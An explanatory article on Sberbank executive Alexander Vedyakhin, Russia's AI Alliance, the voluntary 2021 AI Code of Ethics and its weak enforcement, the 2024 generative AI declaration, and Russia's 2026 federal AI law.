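# Alexander Vedyakhin on AI ethics and regulation, and the Russian AI Alliance's Code of Ethics

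## Who is Alexander Vedyakhin, and what is Russia's AI Alliance?

Alexander Vedyakhin is a Russian banker and the first deputy chairman of the executive board of Sberbank, the country's largest bank. English-language outlets often call him its first deputy CEO. He also chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies that promotes AI and wrote Russia's Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence. Companies and universities first signed the Code in Moscow on 26 October 2021. The Code is soft law, meaning that parties adopt it voluntarily and no court enforces it. In July 2026, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, took a step toward binding rules by passing Russia's first federal AI bill, which the Alliance says it helped to draft.

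### A career in lending and risk

Vedyakhin earned a degree in global economics from Volgograd State Technical University in 1999 and a candidate's degree, roughly a PhD, two years later, according to ESG Congress' *Alexander Vedyakhin*, a conference speaker profile. He started at Sberbank's Volgograd branch as a senior cashier in 1999 and was deputy branch manager when he left in 2008 to become first deputy chairman of a small Ukrainian bank that Sberbank had just bought. After Sberbank took over the Turkish bank DenizBank in 2012, he became its chief risk officer, the executive who judges how much a bank could lose on its loans and other business. Zonebourse's *Alexander Aleksandrovich Vedyakhin*, a market-data profile, lists him in that job until 2015, when he moved to Moscow to do the same for the whole Sberbank group.

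Vedyakhin's responsibility for AI came with his job as Sberbank's group risk officer, in which he also oversaw the bank's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its data science centre. A risk department estimates which borrowers will fail to repay, and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, suits that work well. Sberbank (2018) announced on 14 June 2018 that he would join the executive board as first deputy chairman once the central bank consented. He kept such units after the promotion. ICLRC's *Alexander Vedyakhin*, an undated profile, lists the laboratory and a data science division in his portfolio, along with retail banking, corporate banking and problem assets.

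In a July 2026 interview with the Chinese portal iFeng, Vedyakhin named healthcare and complex production chains as the uses of AI where a mistake has the most serious consequences. This focus may reflect his background, since risk officers sort loans in the same way. This account of the interview comes from *Александр Ведяхин* (2026), an item on В городе N, a Nizhny Novgorod news site that regularly carries Sberbank's announcements.

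In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand sanctioned Vedyakhin and Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref. Both kept their posts. When Vedyakhin went to Shanghai in July 2026 for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the interviews the Alliance publicised were with Chinese outlets.

### Why a bank leads Russian AI

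Sberbank, which trades as Sber, is a state-controlled commercial bank. In 2018 it reported that it held almost one third of Russian banking assets and had more than 145 million customers in 20 countries. At the time, the central bank owned 50% of its capital plus one voting share. The Finance Ministry bought that stake in 2020 with money from the National Wealth Fund, a state reserve. Other investors hold the rest.

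Sberbank's size explains much of its role in Russian AI. Large AI models need money, computing power and data, and Sberbank had all three before most Russian companies had begun to look for them. It could also use the models in its own business. Vedyakhin told iFeng that by July 2026 the bank had issued more than 5 trillion rubles of corporate loans with the help of AI (about $61 billion at late-November 2026 rates), and that AI was helping to approve 60% of its mortgages. AI Alliance Russia, as the association calls itself in English, reports an estimated effect of AI at Sberbank of 475 billion rubles a year, compared with a few billion to tens of billions at a number of other large companies. These figures come from the bank and the Alliance themselves. The Alliance's estimate is based on public data and company reports, and it depends heavily on what each company counts as an "effect".

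bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019) already described Sberbank, the state's chosen partner, as a front-runner in digital innovation with its own supercomputer. A month later, the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced a government subcommittee on AI co-chaired by the economy minister and Gref, which meant the bank's chief was helping to steer national AI policy from the start.

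Sberbank now develops AI for others to use. Its best-known products are GigaChat, a family of large language models, and Kandinsky, which makes images. Both are generative AI, which produces new text, code, pictures or sound on request. The bank says it published 440 scientific papers with its partners in 2025 and obtained over 100 patents. Its main domestic rival is the internet company Yandex. In May 2026 a presidential commission on AI declared both companies' products among the best in the world, according to the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The Kremlin's summary includes no test or ranking to support this claim, and Gref sits on the commission.

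### The Alliance and its founders

On 8 November 2019, at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference, Gref announced that six organisations would form the Alliance: Sberbank, Yandex, the internet group Mail.ru (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign fund. He invited companies of any size to join, according to TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*. EWDN, a trade publication, dates the signing to the following day, with President Vladimir Putin speaking at the conference. The members wanted to gain leading positions on world markets and make it easier to roll out AI in Russia. TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* reported that they also planned to work together on regulations for driverless transport, so rule-making was on the agenda before anyone had drafted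 a code of ethics.

The alliance was not registered as a legal association until 2020. AI Alliance Russia's press release of 1 December, *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020), describes the first council meeting after registration and quotes the director, Kirill Bulatov. Vedyakhin ran Sberbank's AI units at the time and may well have done some of the preparation for founding the alliance, but he does not appear in the press release or the two TASS reports.

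Vedyakhin spoke regularly for the Alliance for some time before he had a title there. When the Code was signed in October 2021, AI Alliance Russia quoted him only as first deputy chairman of Sberbank. He announced the latest count of the Code's signatories in September 2023 and a new Alliance database of research papers in April 2024, again under his Sberbank title. A page on the Alliance's website from that month, AI Alliance Russia (2024), labels Artem Petrov of the farming group Rusagro's technology arm as a member of the supervisory board, but gives Vedyakhin no such label. By 17 July 2026 he had both Sberbank and Alliance titles, according to В городе N's *Александр Ведяхин предложил использовать конференцию AI Journey как международную площадку* (2026), so his chairmanship probably began between April 2024 and July 2026. The Alliance's English home page also gives him the title in two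 items dated June 2026, but those dates look like mistakes because both items cover the Shanghai conference, which took place in July.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko has given Vedyakhin more credit than this. In a column of birthday greetings in the newspaper Kommersant in February 2022, he said that the Code and the state's federal project "Artificial Intelligence" had come about with Vedyakhin's active participation, and that Sberbank had become the federal centre of competence in AI as a result. Birthday tributes are written to please and nobody checks them, and Chernyshenko was praising a partner in the government's own project. His remark is fair evidence that Vedyakhin took part, but it doesn't reliably show how much he did. At the signing, Chernyshenko said that about 500 experts had worked on the Code, according to HSE University, which also contributed to it. Vedyakhin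 said that day that the bank had "considerably contributed".

### Members, bodies and clubs

The membership has spread well beyond the original six, of which Gazprom Neft was the only industrial company. In April 2024 the Alliance's website carried comments from people it called leaders of the Alliance, including managers from the steelmaker Severstal, the property developer Samolet, the fertiliser producer Uralchem and the petrochemicals group Sibur. T-Bank, a competitor of Sberbank, is also a member. The Alliance says it works on education, data, investment, exchange of experience and regulation. Under regulation it lists personal data law, concepts for regulating AI, the ethics of AI use and technical standards.

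The supervisory board is the Alliance's highest body and approves the director, who runs the association day to day. Executives of member companies sit on the board, including Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development. Krainov also chairs the Science Council, which the Alliance set up in February 2024. According to Skoltech, a Moscow technical university with three people on the council, it was meant to gather researchers' views and advise on support for research. A separate Commission admits signatories to the Code and keeps their register, and the Alliance serves as the Commission's secretariat.

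Much of the Alliance's practical work happens in six clubs, where companies from the same industry agree on how to introduce AI and which standards to apply. The clubs cover finance, agribusiness, transport and logistics, telecommunications and IT, healthcare, and construction. The agribusiness club was the first, starting in July 2023, and within months the Alliance launched a platform where agricultural businesses can compare machine-learning models. About 30 hospitals, research institutes and developers joined the healthcare club in February 2024. The telecommunications club first met in April 2026, chaired by the operator Rostelecom, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance and ICT Companies Join Forces to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026). In finance, eleven institutions, including Sberbank and several of its competitors, agreed in November 2025 to use a common method for measuring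 the money they earn or save with AI.

The Alliance's AI Horizons project consulted more than 270 researchers from 36 countries about the coming decade, including when strong AI might appear. Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

### Ties to the state

Gref described the Alliance in 2019 as a public-private partnership, with the Ministry of Economic Development in charge of the subject and a deputy prime minister, Maxim Akimov, as its partner in government. The state was also involved in the Code. Chernyshenko said at the signing that Putin had asked the AI community in December 2020 to write one. The Presidential Administration, the ministry and the government's Analytical Center all supported the drafting, and Sergey Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, attended the ceremony. This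 makes it hard to separate the companies' initiative from the president's request.

In February 2026 Putin created the presidential commission on AI, which is separate from the Commission that looks after the Code. The presidential commission's task is to coordinate the AI work of ministries, regions and the central bank and to analyse the technology's "key risks and threats". Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard to newly created* (2026) lists the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, Gref and a former Yandex executive among the members, but not Vedyakhin. He is connected to the commission through Gref and the Alliance. He said in July that the heads of the Alliance's member companies belong to the president's AI group and lead its key working groups.

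Officials also move to the business side. Valeria Vorobyova, the Alliance's director since March 2025, came from the Ministry of Economic Development, where she oversaw the national AI strategy and the federal AI project (AI Alliance Russia, *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance*, 2025). A far more senior official, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who co-chaired the presidential commission, left the government in October 2026 and became a deputy chairman of Sberbank's executive board. Vedyakhin had welcomed the prospect as a major reinforcement of the team and said the two had worked together a great deal (В городе N, *Александр Ведяхин поддержал возможное назначение Дмитрия Григоренко зампредом правления Сбербанка*, 2026). Grigorenko was to handle the bank's relations with federal and regional authorities, including the use of AI in the public sector. On 26 November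 Putin gave the vacant co-chair's seat to Chernyshenko (Kommersant, *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ*, 2026).

### Two roles at once

Vedyakhin speaks both for a company that sells AI and for the association that writes ethical rules for AI. The two roles can be hard to tell apart, even within a single text. AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026) introduces him with both titles but gives only his Sberbank title with his remarks about the Alliance. AI Alliance Russia's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026) includes his comments on how much freedom to allow AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) alongside a report on an exhibition stand. The stand showed GigaAgent, an agent, and GigaNetwork, a platform for agents, whose names follow Sberbank's Giga brand.

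The overlap extends to the Alliance's technical work. In November 2023 Sberbank proposed that the Alliance adopt MERA, a set of tests for comparing Russian-language AI models, and Sberbank staff then helped build it. Sberbank makes the kind of models that MERA compares, though the Alliance calls MERA independent, and two universities and a subsidiary of MTS also worked on it.

None of this proves bad faith. Industry associations everywhere draw their officers from member companies, and the ICLRC profile puts Vedyakhin's stake in Sberbank at only 0.000027%. Yandex, a direct competitor, sits on the supervisory board and has a reason to object if the rules begin to favour the bank, but its presence gives no one a reason to object to rules that favour AI companies in general over the people who use their products or are affected by their decisions.

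## What does the 2021 Code of Ethics ask for, and has it changed anything?

Besides Putin's request, the national AI strategy and the federal AI project also provided for a code, Kommersant (2021) reported in a supplement on AI. The draft was discussed at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, and at the Civic Chamber, a state advisory body. Before the Code, Sberbank, Yandex and the software developer ABBYY were the only companies in Russia with AI ethics rules, so Sberbank already had its own text when it took part in the drafting.

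Vedyakhin made a commercial case for the Code at the signing on 26 October 2021. He said AI has some independence in its decisions, and "it is not always obvious how exactly those decisions are made". The industry therefore has to build trust, which he called impossible without rules for ethical use. More trust would expand the country's AI industry, according to his statement to AI Alliance Russia. Kommersant reported his view that large corporations had already lost clients and share value over the ethical side of AI, and that the AI ethics committee was one of the most difficult in the bank.

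A company that fears losing clients has a reason to behave well, so the argument is partly convincing. But customers also need a way to tell whether a signatory follows the rules, and that depends on the Code's wording and on who checks compliance.

### What the articles require

The Code covers aspects of the design, introduction and use of AI that Russian law and technical regulation do not address. It applies only to civil systems, not military ones. The term "AI actor" includes developers, data suppliers, customers, operators and the people who write regulations, as well as foreign companies whose systems affect people in Russia.

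The official English translation, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, uses "should" for several different Russian verbs, so only the Russian text shows how strong each duty is. The original has three main levels of duty for actors: "must", "should" and "are recommended to". The translation usually renders the last as "are encouraged to". Even a "must" is weaker than it sounds, because those who join agree only to follow the Code's "recommendations".

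Under Article 1.2, on human autonomy, AI actors "must" take the necessary measures to preserve people's ability to decide and choose for themselves. They must forecast any harm to people's cognitive abilities while creating a system, and must not develop systems that cause such harm on purpose. An app that wears down its users' attention as a side effect would probably comply.

Article 2.1 says actors must give ethics attention in proportion to the risk. They must consider both known and possible risks, including how likely a threat is and how large it could become. The Code has no scale for this and recommends developing a method. Article 3.2 is firmer, saying that actors must not hand moral choices to an AI system and that a person must always answer for what the system does, though "person" here includes a company.

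Article 3.1 uses the word "should" for human supervision. How much supervision an AI system needs depends on its purpose, and keeping logs of its work is one way to provide it. People should be able to cancel or prevent the system's socially and legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable".

The Code only recommends telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Article 2.5 limits this recommendation to cases that affect human rights or critical areas of life, and adds that users should be able to end the conversation. In the questions and answers on the Code's website, AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, the Commission later argued against a general duty to inform users, because such a duty may be unjustified or the use of AI may already be obvious.

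The risk assessment in article 1.5 is also a recommendation. For critical systems, the Code says only that an assessment by a neutral outsider is welcome in special cases, provided it doesn't harm the system's performance, its security or the developer's trade secrets. Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal scholar who helped draft the Code, told HSE University that it prescribes the need for independent assessment, but the text is much weaker than that.

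Article 2.9 deals with strong AI. Its title refers to the control of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each better version then makes the next improvement, but the body of the article doesn't discuss it. The body recommends that actors work together to find and check information about ways of creating strong AI, and to prevent the threats it may bring. It also states that the use of strong AI must be under state control.

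That last sentence uses the word "must" but doesn't name an agency responsible for the job. It also includes no test for when a system counts as strong, and it covers use rather than development, although a self-improving system could become dangerous before anyone uses it. The drafters may have thought strong AI was a long way off. According to Kommersant, experts at a 2021 forum on AI ethics expected it in anywhere from seven years to several decades.

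### A credit-scoring model under article 1.4

Much of the protection against discrimination depends on the word "intentional". For example, a bank might use a model trained on past loans to estimate each applicant's chance of default, and reject anyone above 10%. The model could estimate 8% for one applicant and 12% for another with the same income and repayment history, because the second has a name common in a national group that defaulted more often in the bank's old data. The bank would then reject the second applicant, even though nobody told the model to consider nationality. Krainov of Yandex described this problem at the forum. He said a name or phone number can end up in the data by accident and reveal a person's nationality, and the algorithm adapts to it without the developer noticing.

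Under article 1.4, the bank must take measures to ensure that its algorithms and data do not lead to intentional discrimination. In this example nobody intended to discriminate, so the bank has probably met its duty. The article also recommends methods that detect and prevent discrimination based on race, nationality, gender, political views, religion, age, social and economic status or private life. Those methods could well catch the error, but the bank doesn't have to use them.

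Under an exemption in brackets, rules that an AI actor openly declares for different groups of users cannot count as discrimination, even if the actor sorted the users by those same characteristics. A bank could therefore announce smaller loans for applicants under 23 without breaching the article. There is an ordinary reason for this, since lenders often set terms by age and an open rule at least lets customers look elsewhere. But as worded, the exemption would also cover a declared rule about nationality or religion. Any limit on such rules would have to come from Russian law, which Article 1.3 obliges actors to obey.

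The other articles do little for the rejected applicant. Article 3.2 makes the bank responsible for the result, and an employee should be able to overturn it where that is reasonable, but the applicant has no right to an explanation or an appeal. The Code also contains no tests of whether a system is ethical. At the forum, Alexander Tormasov, the rector of Innopolis University, proposed a stricter approach in which developers would back any claim that a system is ethical with a series of tests, such as whether loan approvals ignore gender and nationality. Different people would write and apply the tests.

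### Joining, ethics officers and the Commission

An organisation joins by applying to the Commission, whose register is public. It is then supposed to appoint an ethics officer, if possible within two months. The officer puts the Code into practice in the organisation and acts as its contact on ethical questions. Draft model rules from October 2023 make the officer an employee of the signatory.

The Code states no penalty for breaking it, but under the Commission's rules a signatory can be removed from the register for a breach. The Commission proposes removals to a supervisory council of state bodies, companies, experts and religious denominations, which seems to be separate from the Alliance's supervisory board. The rules also provide for a yearly report on how signatories carry out the Code, and for a working group that sets criteria for compliance and assesses the results.

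The Commission does not consider how the Code works in ministries, parliament, courts, inspectorates or the Bank of Russia, even though the Code's definition of an AI actor includes regulators. Someone with a complaint about police use of facial recognition would have to take it elsewhere.

The ethics officers elect the Commission and its chairman for two-year terms. The chairman, Andrey Neznamov, heads Sberbank's centre for human-centred AI. Other members come from companies, trade associations, universities, the legal profession and state-linked bodies. The AI Alliance lists no member who represents consumers, borrowers or patients, but the public can send the Commission questions and examples of unethical use. A newer body, listed on the AI Alliance's page *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, includes Commission members, Orthodox priests, a rabbi and a mufti.

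Companies may have a practical motive for joining, because the Code says membership and compliance "may be taken into account" when an AI actor receives support measures. The clause doesn't specify any subsidy or contract, and it is unclear whether any official has ever used it. But applying takes little effort, so even a small chance of state money could justify it.

### From 30 signatories to 1,294

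Organisations were slow to join the code at first. About 30 had joined by November 2021, although Chernyshenko had hoped for up to 100 more by the end of that year. Vedyakhin announced in September 2023 that the number had passed 200. AI Alliance Russia gave the exact figure as 226, from 27 Russian regions and 17 jurisdictions.

The largest jump in signatories came on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined, bringing the total to 820, according to the AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). Only ten signed separately. The rest seem to have joined as "associate signatories" through two industry associations, Russoft and a group of AI laboratories. Associates declare support for the Code but take no part in carrying it out, so they appoint no ethics officers and do no work in the Commission. On these figures, associates made up about half of all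 signatories.

The Code had 27 foreign signatories in September 2024. By mid-2025 it had more than 80, out of a total of over 900, after 33 organisations from 22 countries joined at one forum (AI Alliance, *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition*, 2025). The Alliance's June 2025 list of foreign signatories includes two Ugandan universities and several small African companies. The most recent count, from April 2026, is 1,294 signatories in all.

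### The White Paper and the sector codes

The Commission has also tried to turn the principles into advice by issuing recommendations on self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital imitations of people. Its longest work is *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers 42 questions, from whether AI can replace a judge to whether a teacher may use it to mark homework. Neznamov edited it with two of his Sberbank colleagues and Krainov, who was scientific editor.

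According to its introduction, the book offers starting points for discussion rather than universal answers. But each question has an answer in bold at the top, and in the chapter on privacy the answer tends to be yes. AI scoring in finance, for instance, is ethical if it respects non-discrimination, transparency, data protection and expert control. The book then advises that companies should explain the logic of their decisions and that scoring should not restrict any group's access to basic financial services. This advice is better than article 1.4 because the second recommendation covers a model's effect, whatever the bank intended.

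In a Bank of Russia survey that the White Paper reproduces, 55% of organisations used social media as alternative data for scoring and 47% used geolocation. Such data can easily reveal a person's nationality or religion. Both experts quoted on the question work for lenders, one for Sberbank and one for T-Bank.

The White Paper is more permissive on mass video surveillance than the UNESCO recommendations it cites. It approves of AI surveillance for public safety if the surveillance is lawful and respects human rights, and where no law exists it asks only that citizens be warned. Two pages later it notes that UNESCO's recommendations reject the use of AI for mass surveillance. When the Code was signed in 2021, Chernyshenko said its principles complied with those recommendations.

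Codes for individual industries have progressed unevenly. The Alliance held a signing ceremony for the health code on 25 April, probably in 2025, judging by the order of items in its news list. The education code was still a draft in November 2025. Its introduction called for a procedure by which qualified people would judge whether an AI system is useful, effective and ethically acceptable in teaching.

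The Bank of Russia presented its own code for the financial sector in July 2025, which is also voluntary and offers general guidance instead of strict requirements, as Kuznetsov (2025) wrote in the trade magazine Banking Review. Banks may take their supervisor's advice more seriously than an industry association's, but that is a guess.

### The 2024 declaration on generative AI

In March 2024 the Alliance added a declaration on generative AI, which builds on the Code. According to ITMO University, it followed presidential orders issued after the AI Journey conference of November 2023. The declaration has 14 recommendations for developers and nine for users. As with the Code, joining is voluntary.

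The first four for developers concern safety. Developers should prevent misuse and "incorrect information", test a service before launch and monitor it afterwards, have experts from several fields check whether its output meets moral norms and how well it resists hacking, and study reports of bad output. The next two concern openness. Developers should tell users about the use of generative AI where possible and where it isn't obvious, and label what it produces, visibly or invisibly, where labelling is reasonable and justified.

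Recommendations seven to ten cover dealings with users. Developers should take reasonable steps to make the service safe for everyone, including children, and warn people that AI makes mistakes. The terms of use should remind users that they must not cause harm and that they are liable for spreading incorrect information. Developers should publish those terms, a link to the declaration, a contact for complaints and, if they chose hidden labels, a tool for checking them. They should also state who owns the output and whether users may sell it. The last four recommend research into the consequences of generative AI, respect for the traditions of different peoples and religions, common ethical standards among developers, and public notice of new features and of problems that matter to users.

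Users should not cause harm or break the law with these services, should remember that they are liable for spreading illegal content even if AI made it, and should report incorrect output to the developer. They should not use generative AI for exams and other work that clearly calls for personal creative effort, or where it could mislead others. At work, they should know the legal and professional limits on its use and explain them clearly to others. More generally, they should keep control of the technology, take particular care with children, treat AI as one tool among several, and remember its limits as a source of information.

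The declaration never mentions deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of real people's faces or voices, though its parts on labelling and on misleading others apply to them. But labelling is optional, and a recommendation is unlikely to deter someone who makes a fake to defraud a pensioner. "Incorrect information" is also a wider category than fakes. The declaration's examples for users are content that contradicts the law or accepted moral norms, which could include a true statement that is illegal.

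None of this establishes Vedyakhin's own view of generative AI. The declaration contains no statement by him, and his 2021 and 2023 remarks on the Code concern trust in AI generally and do not mention deepfakes.

### Evidence of an effect

There is no public evidence that the Code has changed how any signatory builds or uses AI. The AI Alliance's long list of published news about the Code covers mostly signings, forums, awards and recommendations. It includes no assessment by the working group on effectiveness, no yearly report, and no censure or removal of a signatory. Some of this work may have happened in private, since the rules require the Commission to give its yearly report to the supervisory council but not to publish it. But Vedyakhin's reason for having a code was trust, and customers cannot trust a check they never hear about.

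At the 2021 forum, participants said that Russian companies did not yet set ethical requirements for AI developers, but that such requirements could become important in choosing suppliers. Asking the code's signatories whether they set them today would help show whether anything has changed.

The most detailed independent study, *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2022), examines the origins of this approach through 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. Papyshev and Yarime found that large technology companies had strongly influenced the rules and had used the opportunity to remove concrete measures from the policy. They call the result a "regulatory gift" from the state to the industry. They argue that the government gave it deliberately, believing that putting local innovation ahead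 of consumer protection would benefit the public. They warn of ethics washing, in which a company uses talk of ethics to look responsible without changing what it does. Krainov came close to conceding the point in 2021, when he said that the Code helps developers avoid known mistakes and also lets companies tell society "we are good".

The interviews explain how the rules came about, but they are now at least four years old and cannot show what signatories did later. Shutova, in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, criticizes Russia's lack of a unified approach to regulating AI, which leaves its norms fragmented and hard to interpret and apply.

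Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2024) made the opposite criticism in an editorial, arguing that Russia could fall behind by writing ethical rules for an industry still largely at the start-up stage. It recalled the Soviet campaign against geneticists in the late 1940s. The comparison is hard to take seriously because the code is voluntary and is not known to have stopped any project.

Defenders of the soft approach mostly base their case on timing. Vladimir Vasilyev, the rector of ITMO University, said of the 2024 declaration that it is better to consider the pitfalls early than to correct mistakes later with bans. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, thinks it is too early to write AI principles into law while the technology is growing so fast. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) also defends the country's hybrid approach to regulation,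 though all three work for Sberbank and Neznamov chairs the Commission.

Others expect the Code to influence later laws. Ibragimov predicted in 2021 that its provisions would be incorporated into technical standards and legislation. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova said much the same at the mass signing in September 2024, and argued that the growing number of participants was making the norms universal. However, about half of those participants had joined only as associates.

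## Does Vedyakhin want AI governed by voluntary rules or by law?

Vedyakhin has supported both. He promoted the voluntary Code in 2021, and in July 2026 he said the Alliance had played an important role in drafting Russia's first federal AI law. Large companies helped write the rules in both cases, and he treats that as a strength.

### Vedyakhin's statements from 2021 to 2026

In October 2021 Vedyakhin based his case for the Code on trust and talked about ethics rather than legislation. Russia had no general AI law at the time, so he did not have to choose between voluntary rules and law.

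By November 2025, Vedyakhin was also talking about law. In *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025), an interview with the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times, he listed "a stimulating regulatory environment" and an ethical foundation for AI among the goals of the Alliance's international work. He also wanted the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, to align their ethical and legal norms. He did not say which norms should be binding. "Stimulating" suggests laws that help companies build AI, for example by easing access to data, more than laws that restrict them.

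His July 2026 comments concerned a law that parliament had passed and Putin was about to sign. He told the Chinese outlet Sina Finance that the Alliance had contributed "a consolidated business position" to the drafting, according to AI Alliance Russia. He said that including big companies had brought the best business practices into public policy.

His position has therefore moved from ethics alone to ethics plus a supportive law. This shift probably had more to do with the state than with a change of mind, since the government wrote the bill and an executive of a state-controlled bank was unlikely to campaign against it. In these statements, he never asked for fines, an independent regulator or a right of appeal for people an AI system has treated badly.

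### The case for soft law

Three of Vedyakhin's colleagues at Sberbank have published a fuller argument, though he may not agree with all of it. Neznamov and colleagues recommend a hybrid of statutes, ethical rules and technical standards rather than soft law alone. They contrast this approach with the European Union's AI Act, a single law for the whole field. They think most countries are wary of such universal laws and prefer rules they can adapt as the technology changes.

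Their best example of the statutory part is the regulatory sandbox, in which the state lifts certain rules for named companies so that they can test a product. On the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, the truck maker KAMAZ and several other companies can test driverless lorries for three years. A law of July 2024 requires sandbox participants to insure themselves against harm to people and property, and a commission investigates who was responsible if something goes wrong. Russia had 16 sandboxes in 2025, mostly in transport and health. Technical standards cover details such as data quality, and the Code covers conduct that the law and the standards do not address.

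Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, all of HSE University, defend soft law more directly in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (2025). They argue that the state can set a general direction while organisations turn it into their own internal rules. In their view, one framework law cannot yet cover so many different technologies, and writing one too early would slow their development. Ethical norms can regulate behaviour in the meantime, and parliament can later make some of them binding.

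There is little evidence that rules hold developers back. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Russian AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This fits their view that the hybrid approach works. But even in 2021, most developers did not see regulation as a major obstacle, and the surveys cannot show how they would react to strict rules, which Russia has never had.

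### The case against it

Soft law is voluntary, and the parts of the hybrid that most clearly protect people are the ones the state enforces, such as compulsory insurance in the sandboxes, mandatory registration of medical AI with the health regulator, and a 2023 law requiring websites to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms. Someone injured by a driverless lorry can at least seek compensation from an insurer, but a borrower wrongly refused a loan by a signatory of the Code has no comparable recourse.

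Critics also object to who writes the rules. Papyshev and Yarime called the early Russian approach a "regulatory gift" to the industry. Even Buryaga and colleagues, who favour soft law, agree with the legal scholar Yu. G. Arzamasov that the government chose the soft model together with AI companies, large corporations, universities and banks.

This has continued since the Code. An earlier government framework for regulating AI expired at the end of 2024, and Neznamov and colleagues report that an association of AI companies, probably the Alliance under another translation of its name, drafted the next one, which runs to 2030. They report discussions of the draft at the upper house of parliament, the digital ministry and a digital economy organisation, but mention no consumer or patient group. They see this as useful coordination. Companies do know the technology best, but they also have the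 most to gain from lenient rules.

### From a law on control to a law on support

A law can solve the problem of enforcement, but companies can lobby over a bill just as they can help to draft a code. The government's first draft of the bill, from spring 2026, would have regulated the use of AI in general. It included a ban on cross-border AI services and rules on liability for harm, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also required that the models the state favours be trained only on Russian data and created only by Russian citizens.

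By 22 June the government had cut the draft from 21 articles to 13 and changed its title from the "principles of state regulation" of AI uses to "support for the development" of AI technologies. The cybersecurity news site SecurityLab (2026), citing the business outlet RBC, reported that most of the controversial requirements were gone.

The bill then passed through the State Duma in 13 days. The Duma announced on 25 June that the government had introduced it. Deputies passed it in first reading on 7 July, according to the state broadcaster Vesti, and in second and third readings the next day, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. Vedomosti reported that Anatoly Aksakov, who heads the Duma's financial markets committee, said on the day of the final vote that the law needed further work. The upper house approved it on 17 July.

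Putin signed the bill, and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

### What the 2026 AI law covers

The law applies only to large foundation models, which it defines as general-purpose models that have at least one billion parameters and that developers can build other software on. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that help determine its output. The definition covers GigaChat, YandexGPT and ChatGPT, but not traditional machine learning or narrow, specialised models. A bank's credit-scoring model is usually narrow, so the new law would not help an applicant whom it rejects because of their name.

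Two classes of model qualify for state support. For both, the developer must be a company majority-controlled by the Russian state or by Russian citizens with no other nationality. The model must process requests and store data in Russia, in data centres that Russian companies own. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The classes differ in how much of the work the developer must do itself. For a sovereign model, the developer must control every stage and be able to repeat the whole process, including the training and the starting values of the parameters. A national model can use foreign components if they have an open-source licence. A Russian company could therefore adapt a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek and apply for national status, but not for sovereign status.

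The government still has to decide how the check on values will work. Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, said it was important "to give Russian AI its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). His remark explains the political purpose but gives developers little practical guidance. An examiner can test only a small sample of the questions a chatbot can answer.

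The main safety duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. According to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), these developers must take security measures, set rules for operating the model and keep technical documents detailed enough for someone to assess the model's safety. A developer who never seeks either status avoids these duties. The law resembles the Code in that a company takes on obligations by applying to join.

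A company that hopes to sell AI to hospitals or ministries may in practice have to apply, however. The government can reserve certain uses, such as state information systems, for sovereign and national models. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev wants such models to have priority in education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure, Profile magazine reported in November 2026.

Labelling stays optional for people who make AI content, much as in the Alliance's 2024 declaration. But the law requires providers of large models to make it possible to add a warning label to audio, video and images. Social platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must also let people add one.

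### What business gained

Vedyakhin's claim that business influenced the law is credible. The oil company Rosneft, the grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the online retailer Wildberries and several industry associations all opposed the earlier draft. They warned that it would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and double the time needed to bring products to market. They also said that every Russian model used foreign components and open datasets, and that there was too little freely available text in Russian. The government then removed the rules on Russian data and Russian citizens. The cost estimate came from companies that wanted a change, but their point about data is hard to dispute.

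The Alliance's role is less clear. SecurityLab does not name it among the objectors, although it may have been one of the associations. Denuo gives much of the credit to a presidential council on civil legislation, whose experts had complained that parts of the first draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The liability and copyright provisions disappeared after that criticism. The rewritten bill also dropped support for data centres, which was a loss for business.

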